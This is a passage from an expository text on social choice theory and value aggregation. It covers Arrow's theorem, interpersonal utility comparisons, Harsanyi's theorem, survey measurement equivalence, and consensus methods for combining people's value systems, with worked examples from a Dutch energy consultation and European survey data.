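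Goldin and Reck studied this problem using records from a large US company that made enrolment the default in April 1998. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent among workers hired before the change and 85.9 per cent among those hired after it. By the formula, 63.2 per cent of workers were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred enrolment. Workers who followed the default seemed less likely to prefer enrolment. If they had the same preferences as consistent workers of similar pay, age, sex and race, about 71 per cent of them preferred it. If instead, among similar workers, those who followed the default had the least at stake, the figure was 56 per cent. The data alone could not show which assumption was better, but under either one, most of the workforce preferred enrolment.

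A researcher who mistakes a context for a frame can miss the preferences the study was meant to find. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season changes which is better. If a researcher treats the epidemic as a frame for the million people who all switch from freedom to safety, and counts choices of safety, then *Y*₁ = 1 and *Y*₀ = 0, and the formula becomes 0/0. It gives no estimate because nobody chose the same option with and without the epidemic, even though the million people agree completely with one another.

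## Comparing values between people

In the admissions example, average utility favoured information on Pell Grants only on the assumption that a unit of utility means the same for every student. Most methods of estimating values provide no evidence for or against this assumption. They may show that Amber values freedom more than safety, but not whether freedom matters more to her than safety matters to her neighbour. Many aggregation rules require this kind of judgement, which is called an *interpersonal comparison*.

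### Rankings alone

Suppose Amber and two neighbours rank three values:

| | Amber | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Freedom | Safety | Livelihoods |
| Second | Safety | Livelihoods | Freedom |
| Third | Livelihoods | Freedom | Safety |

Amber and Chloe put freedom above safety, Amber and Ben put safety above livelihoods, and Ben and Chloe put livelihoods above freedom. Majority votes on each pair therefore form a cycle and give no overall ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

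In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might have to meet:

- It works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always returns a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone puts one option above another, so does the rule.
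- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences the rule follows whatever the others prefer.
- The order of two options depends only on how people order those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

The proof shows that the other conditions concentrate power in one person. A group prevails on a pair of options if the rule follows the group when its members agree on that pair and everyone else disagrees with them. All three neighbours prevail as a group because the rule respects unanimity. Suppose that Amber and Ben together prevail against Chloe. Given the rankings above, the rule must put safety above livelihoods. If it also puts safety above freedom, it follows Ben against the other two. If it doesn't, it ranks freedom at least level with safety and therefore above livelihoods, so it follows Amber against the other two. By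 independence, the same person wins whenever the three divide over that pair in the same way, whatever they think of the remaining value. Repeating the argument shrinks any group that prevails to a single person.

That person's power then extends to other pairs. Suppose the person is Ben, who gets his way when he alone puts safety above freedom. He ranks safety first, freedom second and livelihoods third, while Amber and Chloe put freedom first. The rule puts safety above freedom because Ben does, and freedom above livelihoods because all three do. It must then put safety above livelihoods, even if Amber and Chloe both rank them the other way. Similar steps show that Ben is a dictator over every pair.

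The Borda count gets around the theorem by violating independence, which is why adding green to the list of colours could put red ahead of blue. Another way around it is to assume that some combinations of rankings never occur. If the options lie along a line, such as closing times from early to late, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people always gives a ranking. This assumption may hold for closing times, but lists of values have no such order. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, and people whose favourites lie at different points on it can produce the deadlock above.

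People can also grade each option, for instance from "excellent" to "terrible", and a rule can rank the options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this rule meets Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. Value questionnaires already collect answers of this kind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's applies. Grading avoids comparing how well off people are, but it still requires "good" to mean much the same to everyone. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) similarly argues that social choice can do without interpersonal comparisons of welfare in the narrow sense, but that the old claim that it needs comparisons is more plausible in a broader sense.

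### When utilities can be added

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid Arrow's conclusion is to use richer information than rankings. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough if those strengths can't be compared between people. Suppose closing the bars lowers Amber's utility by 3 units and raises Ben's by 2. If each person's utility is measured in its own unit, a researcher could just as well halve the size of Ben's unit and record his gain as 4, which would make it larger than Amber's loss. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if researchers can measure each person's gains and losses but cannot compare them between people.

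There are two kinds of comparison, as the economist John Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). Someone with a spare concert ticket who wonders which friend would enjoy it most is comparing *differences* in utility. Someone who wonders which friend is worst off is comparing *levels*. Each kind of information permits different rules:

| What researchers can compare | What they can change without losing information | Rule this permits |
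|---|---|---|
| Each person's own ranking | Any numbers, if each person's order stays the same | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Each person's own gains and losses | Each person's zero and unit, separately | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels between people | All the numbers together, if their overall order stays the same | Choosing what is best for the worst-off person |
| Differences between people | Each person's zero separately, and one shared unit | The sum of utilities |

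In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that, with the information in the last row, the sum is the only rule that meets five conditions. The rule must rank the options whatever people's utilities are, respect unanimity, and order any two options using only people's utilities for those two. It must also ignore who has which utility, and give the same ranking if a researcher moves anyone's zero or changes the shared unit.

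d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, give a short proof. Suppose one option gives Amber 5 and Ben 1, and another gives Amber 2 and Ben 4. Names do not matter, so the first option is as good as one that gives Amber 1 and Ben 5. Now raise Amber's zero by 1 and Ben's by 4. The first option becomes 0 for Amber and 1 for Ben, and the second becomes 1 for Amber and 0 for Ben. These differ only in the names, so the options tie. The same steps show that any two options with equal sums tie. If one option has a larger sum, take the same amount from everyone in it until the sums are equal. The reduced version ties with the other option, and everyone prefers the original to the reduced version, so the original ranks higher.

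The theorem offers less support for the sum than it may seem to, because its assumption about information excludes any rule that favours the worst-off person from the start. Moving people's zeros changes who is worst off. Such rules become available again if researchers can compare levels as well as differences. The theorem also does not show how to find the shared unit. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that somebody has to choose comparable utilities beforehand, that others may disagree with the choice, and that the theory can hardly settle the disagreement.

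### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi reached a sum without assuming comparable units. When he published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* in 1955, many economists had given up on defining social welfare as a sum of individual utilities. His argument has three premises about gambles, in which each outcome has a known probability:

1. Each person's preferences obey expected utility theory. This means that a researcher can assign a number to each outcome so that the person ranks gambles by their average number, weighted by probability.
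2. Society's ranking of gambles also obeys expected utility theory.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

It follows that society ranks gambles by a weighted sum:

social utility = *w*₁ × (utility of person 1) + … + *w*ₙ × (utility of person *n*).

By the third premise, society's utility for a gamble depends only on each person's utility for it. If a coin toss decides which of two gambles takes place, the first two premises imply that each person's utility for the mixture is the average of their utilities for the two gambles, and that society's utility is the average of its own two. With other probabilities, the averages are weighted by those probabilities. A function that preserves all these averages must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

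These premises do not determine the weights, which can even be zero or negative. Ensuring that they are all positive requires the further premise that society prefers an option if somebody prefers it and nobody is against it. Choosing the weights also involves comparing utilities between people. Doubling all of Amber's utilities and halving her weight leaves society's preferences unchanged, so giving everyone a weight of 1 means little until somebody has chosen the units for each person's utilities.

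Sen and John Weymark object that the numbers may not measure how well off people are. They only represent people's choices between gambles, which also depend on how cautious people are. Suppose well-being has its own scale, and each person's utility for gambles is the square root of their well-being. Compare an option that gives two people a well-being of 4 each with one that gives them 0 and 9. The unequal option has the higher total well-being (9 against 8), but the equal option has the higher sum of square roots (4 against 3). A society that follows Harsanyi's formula with equal weights would therefore choose the equal option, whereas utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, would choose the unequal one.

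Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that there was no such independent scale. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but the word "well-being" did not determine whether a gain from 0 to 4 was larger than one from 4 to 9. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word one reasonable meaning rather than confusing two quantities. Others have looked for an answer in the theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that a proposal by Broome and Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds the proposal inadequate on normative grounds. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without examining it further, and those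 who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it.

A different objection concerns equality. In an example that Peter Diamond devised in 1967 and Ben-Porath and others later extended, twins with identical tastes may each receive one unit of utility:

| | First twin, second twin if heads | First twin, second twin if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the first twin | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Toss for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
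| Same fate | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

With equal weights, the expected sum is 1 in every row, so society should be indifferent between all three. Many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to favour the first twin. Expected utility theory rules out this preference for society, because favouring one twin is as good as favouring the other, and a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either. Many people also prefer the twins to have the same outcome, since they then end up equal. But each twin has an even chance of the unit in both of the last two rows, so by the third premise society must be indifferent between those two rows.

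Harsanyi answers that people should judge risks to themselves and inequalities between others by the same standard. On this view, someone who would accept an even chance of 1 or 0 in place of a certain half has no reason to object when one person gets 1 and another gets 0. A society that follows the formula can still favour equal incomes, since an extra euro usually adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one. A defender could also count having had a fair chance as part of the outcome. The toss would then be better for the second twin, and the example would no longer conflict with the premises. But describing outcomes in enough detail can make any choice fit the theory, as with the guest who refuses the largest piece of cake.

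### Robbins and the exchange of places

Both theorems leave open whether anyone can compare Amber's loss with Ben's gain. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can make this comparison scientifically, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction. Arrow took a similar view, so he allowed only rankings into his framework.

Harsanyi replies that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's place. Amber should not ask how she would feel about closed bars if she were a nurse with her present tastes. She has to imagine having Ben's upbringing, experience and temperament as well as his job. Harsanyi writes this as

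utility of person *i* in position *A* = *V*(*A*, *R*ᵢ),

where *R*ᵢ lists the characteristics that explain why the person's tastes differ from other people's. *V* stands for the psychological laws that turn positions and characteristics into utility, and it is the same function for everyone. Nobody knows *V* well, so Amber will make mistakes, particularly about people from a very different background. But a judgement that can be mistaken is not for that reason meaningless.

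Harsanyi admits this can fail. Someone who sees nothing in esoteric abstract art may have no way to tell whether its admirers enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few public decisions depend on such cases. That may be true of decisions about medical care and income, but conflicts between values are often more like the art example. A secular official would find it hard to imagine how much a religious community loses when a law forbids one of its traditions.

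Rough comparisons can be enough for some decisions. In Sen's example, however much Nero enjoyed the burning of Rome, we can say that the other Romans lost more. Suppose that if the bars close, Amber loses 3 of her units and Ben gains 10 of his, and that each of his units is worth between 0.5 and 2 of hers. Ben's gain is then worth between 5 and 20 of Amber's units, so closure is better throughout the range. If he gains only 2, his gain is worth between 1 and 4 of her units, and the comparison does not show whether closure is better.

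### Putting people on one scale

Instead of judging how much each person cares, a researcher can rescale everyone's utilities by a fixed procedure, which is called *normalisation*. One procedure gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Another divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so that everyone has the same variance. The two can choose different policies. Here Amber wants her café to stay open as usual, and Ben thinks that closing everything would only drive people to crowded house parties:

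| | Amber | Ben | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay open | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| Close early | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| Takeaway only | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Close everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both original scales run from 0 to 10, so equalising the ranges just divides every score by 10, and closing early ranks higher. But Amber's scores are bunched near the bottom and have a standard deviation of 4.2, compared with 5 for Ben's. Equalising the variances therefore stretches her scores more than his, and staying open ranks higher.

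Neither procedure clearly treats Amber and Ben more equally. The range depends only on each person's highest and lowest scores, so one extreme score can shrink all the others. The variance depends on every score, but it also changes when the list of options changes. Suppose a council adds a proposal to ban cafés for good, which Amber scores −90 and Ben scores 0. Her standard deviation rises to about 37, and closing early now wins with equal variances too, although nobody wanted the new proposal. Normalisation avoids comparing people directly by giving up independence, as the Borda count does. Both procedures also give someone who hardly cares about any of the options as much influence as someone whose business depends on them.

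Many methods for estimating values normalise them without anyone having defended the choice. The Súdwest-Fryslân consultation gave every resident 100 points, and several programs make each person's weights add up to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit depends on how consistently a person chooses, so adding scores across people gives more influence to those who choose more consistently, whether or not they care more. Harsanyi's theorem does not supply a better unit for these studies because they rarely ask about gambles.

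### Survey scales across countries

Survey researchers face the same problem when they compare average ratings between countries. They usually assume that

answer = starting point + slope × strength of the value + noise,

with a separate starting point and slope for each question. Comparisons then require one of three degrees of equivalence. *Configural* equivalence means that the same questions reflect the same value in every country. *Metric* equivalence means that the slopes are also the same, so researchers can compare how strongly a value goes together with, say, attitudes to immigration. With *scalar* equivalence the starting points match as well, and researchers can compare averages. Metric equivalence is like a shared unit of utility, and scalar equivalence adds a shared zero.

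Suppose people in two countries value security equally, at 5, and the slope is 0.8 in both. If the starting point is 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, perhaps because the second country's translation uses a stronger word for "secure", the average answers are 5.0 and 4.5. A researcher who assumes scalar equivalence would conclude that the second country values security less. The usual test can detect the problem if the other questions about security do not show the same gap. But if everyone in the second country avoids high ratings, and this lowers all their answers equally, the data look the same as if they cared less about security. Passing the test therefore suggests that the questions work consistently, but it does not prove that people in the two countries use the scale the same way.

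Value surveys that cover many countries usually fail the scalar test. In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Shalom Schwartz tested the short version of Schwartz's questionnaire on data from 20 countries. They had to merge some neighbouring values to get seven they could tell apart. The seven values passed the configural and metric tests, but not the scalar test across all 20 countries. Researchers have since developed looser tests, which allow some questions to work differently between countries, or all of them to work slightly differently.

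Christian Welzel and others argued in 2021 that such failures matter much less than most researchers think. When a country's average is close to the end of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, so answers to different questions correlate weakly and the country fails the test even if people understood the questions. Welzel's group also sees a value index as a sum of separate components, which need not rise and fall together. They would judge an index by whether its national averages are related to other national characteristics as theory predicts.

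Bart Meuleman, Davidov and others replied that statistical models for answers in ordered categories can deal with the ends of the scale. They also pointed out that relating national averages to anything else assumes the averages are comparable. If people in richer countries use a scale differently, for example, the averages could vary with national income even if values did not.

Strong links with outside measures are still some evidence that large differences between countries are real, but they are much weaker evidence for a half-point gap, which a translation could produce. A ranking of each person's own values is safer than an average rating because a general habit of giving high or low ratings does not affect it, although a badly translated question still does. How serious a failed test is therefore also depends on what information an aggregation rule uses from the answers.

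The same difficulty arises when comparing one person at two times. If Amber's rating of freedom falls between January and March, recalibration may have moved her starting point, just as a translation can move a country's. Adding her January and March utilities also requires a shared unit, which Kulkarni and Neth (2020) assume in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* when they sum people's utilities over time. Because Amber remembers January, she may be able to compare herself then and now better than she can compare herself with Ben. But her present state may influence what she recalls, as with the then-test. Normalising each month separately would erase any real increase in how much everything matters to her, but her ratings alone are not enough to tell whether such an increase occurred.

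## One consensus or several

A council may not know whether freedom matters more to Amber than safety matters to Ben, but it can still look for a value system close to both of theirs. Lera-Leri and colleagues propose writing each person's value system as a list of numbers and choosing the consensus with the smallest total distance to everyone's list. They combine the interpretations in one calculation and the priorities in another.

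### Distance and the parameter *p*

For any candidate consensus *S*, the total distance is

*U*ₚ = [sum over people *i* and entries *j* of *w*ᵢ × |*R*ᵢ[*j*] − *S*[*j*]|^*p*]^(1/*p*).

Here *R*ᵢ[*j*] is person *i*'s number for entry *j*, such as the rank of safety, and *w*ᵢ is that person's influence. The parameter *p* runs from 1 to infinity and determines how much large gaps count compared with small ones.

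Suppose five people with equal influence give safety weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1:

| *p* | Consensus | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (median) | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.40 (mean) | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| ∞ | 0.55 (midpoint of the extremes) | 1.65 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

With *p* = 1, raising the consensus slightly brings it closer to everyone above it and moves it the same distance away from everyone below it. The best position therefore has as many people above it as below it. With *p* = 2, squaring makes large gaps count for more, which moves the consensus towards the person at 1. As *p* grows, the largest gap outweighs all the others, and in the limit only the people at the two extremes affect the result.

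### A consensus for Súdwest-Fryslân

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 795 participants in the Dutch energy consultation, using value systems estimated from their points and comments. Everyone had equal influence. The consensus position of each value, where 1 is first and 5 is last, depends on *p*:

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 10 | *p* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
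| Nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Leadership | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Self-determination | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

Two values count as tied if their positions differ by 0.05 or less. At *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness ties with nature and landscape for first place. From *p* = 2 to *p* = 10, cost-effectiveness leads alone. The other three values tie for last from *p* = 1 to *p* = 10, and all five tie at *p* = ∞.

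A council can learn almost nothing about its residents from the tie at *p* = ∞. If one participant ranks a value first and another ranks it last, the midpoint is third place, whatever the other 793 think. Larger surveys are more likely to include both extremes for every value.

The interpretations, tables of 1s and 0s for whether a value is relevant to a policy, become just as uninformative. At *p* = 2, each entry in the consensus table is the share of participants who have a 1 there. The highest shares are 45.2 per cent for leadership under the policy in which the municipality leads, and 39.6 per cent for self-determination under the one in which residents do it themselves. Since no share reaches half, the median is 0 for all 30 entries. At *p* = ∞, all 30 are 0.5, because for every entry at least one participant has a 0 and at least one has a 1.

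With either table, every policy gets the same score, so the ranking of values makes no difference to the decision. Replacing the zeros with halves reduces the largest gap between a participant's entry and the consensus from 1 to 0.5, but raises the average gap from about 0.09 to 0.5. The mean keeps more information. If all five values have equal weight, the table for *p* = 2 gives the same top three policies as the points do, in the same order. Even so, cost-effectiveness may lead partly because the estimation method starts by treating it as relevant to every policy.

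### A consensus for Europe

In their second application, Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the values of 34 countries, using the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. They took the share of a country's people who call religion important in their lives as the country's priority for "religiosity", and the remaining share as its priority for "permissiveness". The priority for religiosity is 0.94 in Georgia and 0.22 in Czechia. For the interpretations, they used the average views of religious and non-religious people on divorce and on same-sex couples as parents, rescaled from −1 to 1.

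The consensus puts religiosity first if its priority exceeds 0.5:

| Influence of each country | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 3 | *p* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| By population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

When countries have equal influence, religiosity always comes first, though only narrowly at *p* = 1. When influence depends on population, permissiveness comes first at *p* = 1 and *p* = 2, mainly because of Germany, France and Britain, where most people do not call religion important. The verdict on same-sex parents also changes. At *p* = 1, the weighted sum of the consensus interpretations is −0.17 with equal influence and 0.11 with influence based on population.

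The two rows give the same result at *p* = ∞ because population stops mattering. A country with 20 times the influence of another counts 20 times as much at *p* = 1. At *p* = 10, the extra influence has the same effect as making its gap 20^(1/10) = 1.35 times as large, and as *p* approaches infinity it has no effect. The result of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia and Czechia, (0.94 + 0.22) / 2. The other 32 countries could take any positions between those two without changing the result.

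The choice between equal influence and influence by population depends on the purpose of the consensus. A body in which every state has one vote might treat countries equally, but a description of what Europeans value should count people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of ways to represent many viewpoints in one system, treats both kinds of weighting as normative choices. The figure of 0.495 is the easiest to interpret because averaging national shares by population gives roughly the share of people in the 34 countries who call religion important. If Lera-Leri and colleagues had combined people instead of countries, each person would have counted as 1 or 0. Slightly under half would have been 1, so the consensus at *p* = 1 would have given religiosity no priority.

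These numbers probably do not measure religiosity and permissiveness as competing values. The survey question about religion does not mention permissiveness, and a person may care about both or neither. The share of religious people in a country also does not show how strongly anyone prefers one value to the other. The interpretations reflect whether respondents approve of the two acts. Religious Danes' answers give divorce 0.53 under religiosity, although few of them would claim that divorce promotes religion. Non-religious Georgians, whom the method labels permissive, score same-sex parenthood at −0.60 and divorce at −0.32. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the case as a simplified illustration, and it shows how much *p* and the weighting can matter, but it is weak evidence about what Europeans value.

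### Is the median utilitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 "utilitarian" and *p* = ∞ "egalitarian". The labels go back to *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016), which derives three principles of social choice from this family of distances. It associates *p* = 1 with Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, and *p* = ∞ with John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) also connects *p* = 1 with maximum individual freedom, which is a different ideal from maximum utility.

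The median maximises total utility if each step between the consensus and a person's own position lowers that person's utility by the same amount, and that amount is the same for everyone. *Settling the Score* (2023) makes this assumption explicit by defining utilitarian welfare as minus the sum of distances. *Nash Welfare and Facility Location* (2023) likewise treats the median as utilitarian when a group chooses where along a line to put a facility. The assumption is reasonable for a bus stop, since someone who lives twice as far away has to walk twice as far, but it is less obvious for values. If a consensus twice as far from someone's values is four times as bad for them, the mean maximises total utility, and *p* = 2 should be called utilitarian.

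A person's distance from the consensus may also have little to do with their utility. Amber could have nearly the same values as the consensus and still lose her café because of a decision based on it, while the same decision might barely affect someone with very unusual values. The person furthest from the consensus could be wealthy, and so not badly off in Rawls's sense.

*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends *p* = ∞ for decisions that greatly affect a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps, and an intermediate *p* to correct a participatory budget in which too few poorer residents took part. But raising *p* gives more influence to people with unusual values, whether or not they are disabled or poor. If poorer residents hold much the same range of values as others, only in different proportions, raising *p* may not help them. Giving each poorer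 participant a larger *w*ᵢ would correct for low turnout more directly.

The value of *p* at which the method shifts from "utilitarian" to "egalitarian" is also not fixed. Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest computing the consensus for many values of *p* and finding where it is equally far from the results at the two ends of the range. That point was near *p* = 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. Because it depends on the data, the same *p* can give a result closer to one end for priorities and closer to the other for interpretations.

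### Extreme and exaggerated answers

Suppose the fifth person in the earlier example really gives safety a weight of 0.6 but reports 1. The median stays at 0.30. The mean rises from 0.32 to 0.40, and the midpoint rises from 0.35 to 0.55, close to the 0.6 this person wanted. In a group of a thousand, the same exaggeration would move the mean by only 0.0004, but it could still move the midpoint by 0.2. An error in estimating one person's values would have the same effect as an exaggeration.

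When each person reports a single number and the median is used, nobody can gain by misreporting. People above the median can change it only by reporting a number below it, which moves it away from them. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) shows that if a council wants to minimise *U*ₚ for some other *p* but uses the median, the result is at most 2^(1 − 1/*p*) times the minimum. That is 1.41 times for *p* = 2 and twice for *p* = ∞. No other rule that prevents people from gaining by misreporting and uses no randomness has a better guarantee.

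But a value system contains many numbers, and taking the median of each separately can produce a result that is not a value system. For example, if Amber gives all her weight to freedom, Ben all his to safety and Chloe all hers to livelihoods, the median weight of every value is 0.

### When the consensus overturns a unanimous verdict

Combining priorities and interpretations separately creates another problem. Suppose a council proposes to move all café tables outdoors. Amber cares only about freedom, and Ben cares only about safety:

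| | Weight of freedom | Weight of safety | Plan's effect on freedom | Plan's effect on safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Amber thinks the plan lets cafés stay open but will crowd the pavements. Ben thinks the plan is safer because of the fresh air but leaves customers little choice. Both support it, yet it is rejected under the averaged value system, because 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.25. With only two people, the midpoint equals the mean.

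The averages don't show who holds which interpretation. Amber and Ben each see a benefit under the value they care about and a harm under the one they ignore, but once the method separates interpretations from priorities, the harms count as much as the benefits. The error can be smaller than this. For Georgia and Czechia, averaging the two countries' scores for divorce gives −0.12, and scoring divorce with their averaged value system gives −0.14.

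Similar conflicts are well known in other fields. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes three judges who must award damages if a defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused harm:

| | Duty | Negligence | Harm caused | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second judge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third judge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
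| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

Every judge would refuse damages, but a majority accepts each of the three conditions, and together these require damages. Requiring more than a two-thirds majority on each condition would prevent the conflict here. If the court accepted all three, fewer than a third of the judges would have rejected each one, so at least one judge would have accepted them all. Raising the threshold does not work for more complicated decisions. Nehring shows that if a decision requires any two of four conditions, every rule that combines opinions on each condition separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict, unless one person dictates the result.

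Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove a related result in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. If a group combines its members' probabilities separately from their utilities, and respects unanimity about both probabilities and the final choice, one person must dictate the group's probabilities. Similar conflicts can arise with interpretations, even though they are not probabilities, because expected utility is also a sum of products.

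It may sometimes be acceptable to overturn a unanimous verdict. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country in which everyone wants a bridge to a neighbour that is modernising quickly. Some expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The others treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to carry too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin argues that this agreement gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge, because the two groups want it for conflicting reasons.

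Amber and Ben's agreement may be equally fragile. Ben should oppose the plan if Amber is right that crowded pavements will spread infection, and Amber should oppose it if Ben is right about how little choice customers will have. The council might therefore ask them to compare reasons before it decides. Abia Alonso and colleagues similarly suggest that discussion could bring people closer to a shared understanding of a value before anyone combines their value systems, but they warn that groups can also become polarised or suppress dissent.

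But Mongin's argument does not justify the score of −0.25. Mongin holds that when people agree for conflicting reasons, an observer has no basis for choosing either way, so the council would have no more reason to reject the plan than to accept it. The argument is also stronger for predictions, which can be false, than for interpretations like those of the two mourners. They could learn every fact about each other's customs and still disagree about which clothes show respect.

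For Nehring, whether a group's agreement should settle a matter depends on the group's relation to the decision. Agreement is enough when the members are deciding for themselves and share an interest in the outcome, but if they share responsibility for a decision about others, as judges do, they also need good reasons. By this test, a consensus should not overturn residents' wishes about their own street, but it might overturn an expert panel's verdict. Those who accept such a restriction on unanimity can still combine the two parts separately. For probabilities and utilities, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that a suitably restricted unanimity condition leads to a weighted sum of each.

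### Choosing a consensus by its decisions

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose the principle of *minimal decision divergence*, which compares two value systems by the decisions they lead to rather than by their numbers. In a participatory budget, each resident's value system would lead to a list of projects to fund. The method would look for the consensus whose list is as similar as possible to the residents' lists.

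In the café tables example, any consensus that accepts the plan diverges from neither Amber's decision nor Ben's, which rules out the averaged one. But many value systems would accept the plan, including Amber's and Ben's, which give opposite reasons. Adding more decisions would narrow the choice, but it would also make the result depend on which decisions the council included, just as a Borda count depends on the list of options.

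If all the decisions are known in advance, the council could combine people's verdicts directly. It needs a consensus value system mainly for decisions that nobody has considered yet, and matching past decisions does not guarantee a good match on future ones. The principle also does not specify which *p* to use when people's decisions differ. Abia Alonso and colleagues present the principle as a direction for future research and warn that methods designed for one kind of decision may take too much computing power to be practical.

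### Several agreements

A single consensus may represent nobody. If half of a town gives safety a weight of 0.1 and the other half gives it 0.9, the mean is 0.5, which no resident holds. When people's interpretations differ widely, Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest grouping similar ones and then computing a consensus for each group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* builds this grouping into its definition of a society's value system, which consists of several value systems and a function that assigns each person to one of them.

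Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues developed a method that forms the groups and the agreements at the same time. Each person has two *confidence bounds*, which limit how far they are willing to move from their own interpretations and from their own priorities. The method is decentralised, which means that people's software assistants could run it by exchanging numbers with one another, without a central database. It has four steps:

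1. Link two people if the distance between their interpretations, and the distance between their priorities, are both smaller than either person's bounds.
2. Give each person a working copy of their value system. Move it a little towards the copies of the people they are linked to, and a little back towards the original.
3. Remove links between people whose copies are now too far apart, and add links between those whose copies have come close enough.
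4. Repeat, making the pull towards the originals weaker each time, until everyone who is still connected has the same copy. That copy is the group's agreement.

Under certain conditions, the agreement maximises the sum of the members' utilities. For interpretations, a person's utility is

−(sum over options and values of [(agreed score − own score) / (1 − own weight of the value)]²).

The division makes people more sensitive to score changes under values they care about. In the car-sharing example, the four friends score the private car 7, 3, 3 and 1 for safety, and they weight safety at 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Moving the agreed score one point away from a friend's own score lowers utility by (1/0.4)² = 6.25 for the nervous driver, whose weight is 0.6, but by only about 2 for the third friend, whose weight is 0.3. If all four formed one group, they would agree on a score of about 3.1, although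 their plain average is 3.5.

This formula compares utilities between people without any evidence that the comparison is right. Someone who gives safety a weight of 0.9 has 25 times as much influence on the safety scores as someone who gives it 0.5. People could therefore gain influence by claiming to care about only one value.

The bounds also protect people less than they seem to. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues want them to limit how far an agreement can be from each member's own value system, but the procedure checks only the distance between the current copies. Suppose five people choosing between freedom and safety weight safety at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each has a bound of 0.3. Each is close enough to the next to form a link, so all five can end up at 0.5. The first and last would then have moved by 0.4, more than their bound allows. A final check could let people leave an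 agreement that is too far from where they started.

### What the groups look like

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch consultation and on the European value systems from the earlier study. They did not have data on how far people were willing to compromise. They instead gave everyone the same bounds, which they took from the distances between all pairs of people or countries:

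| Bounds | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Lowest three quarters of distances | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

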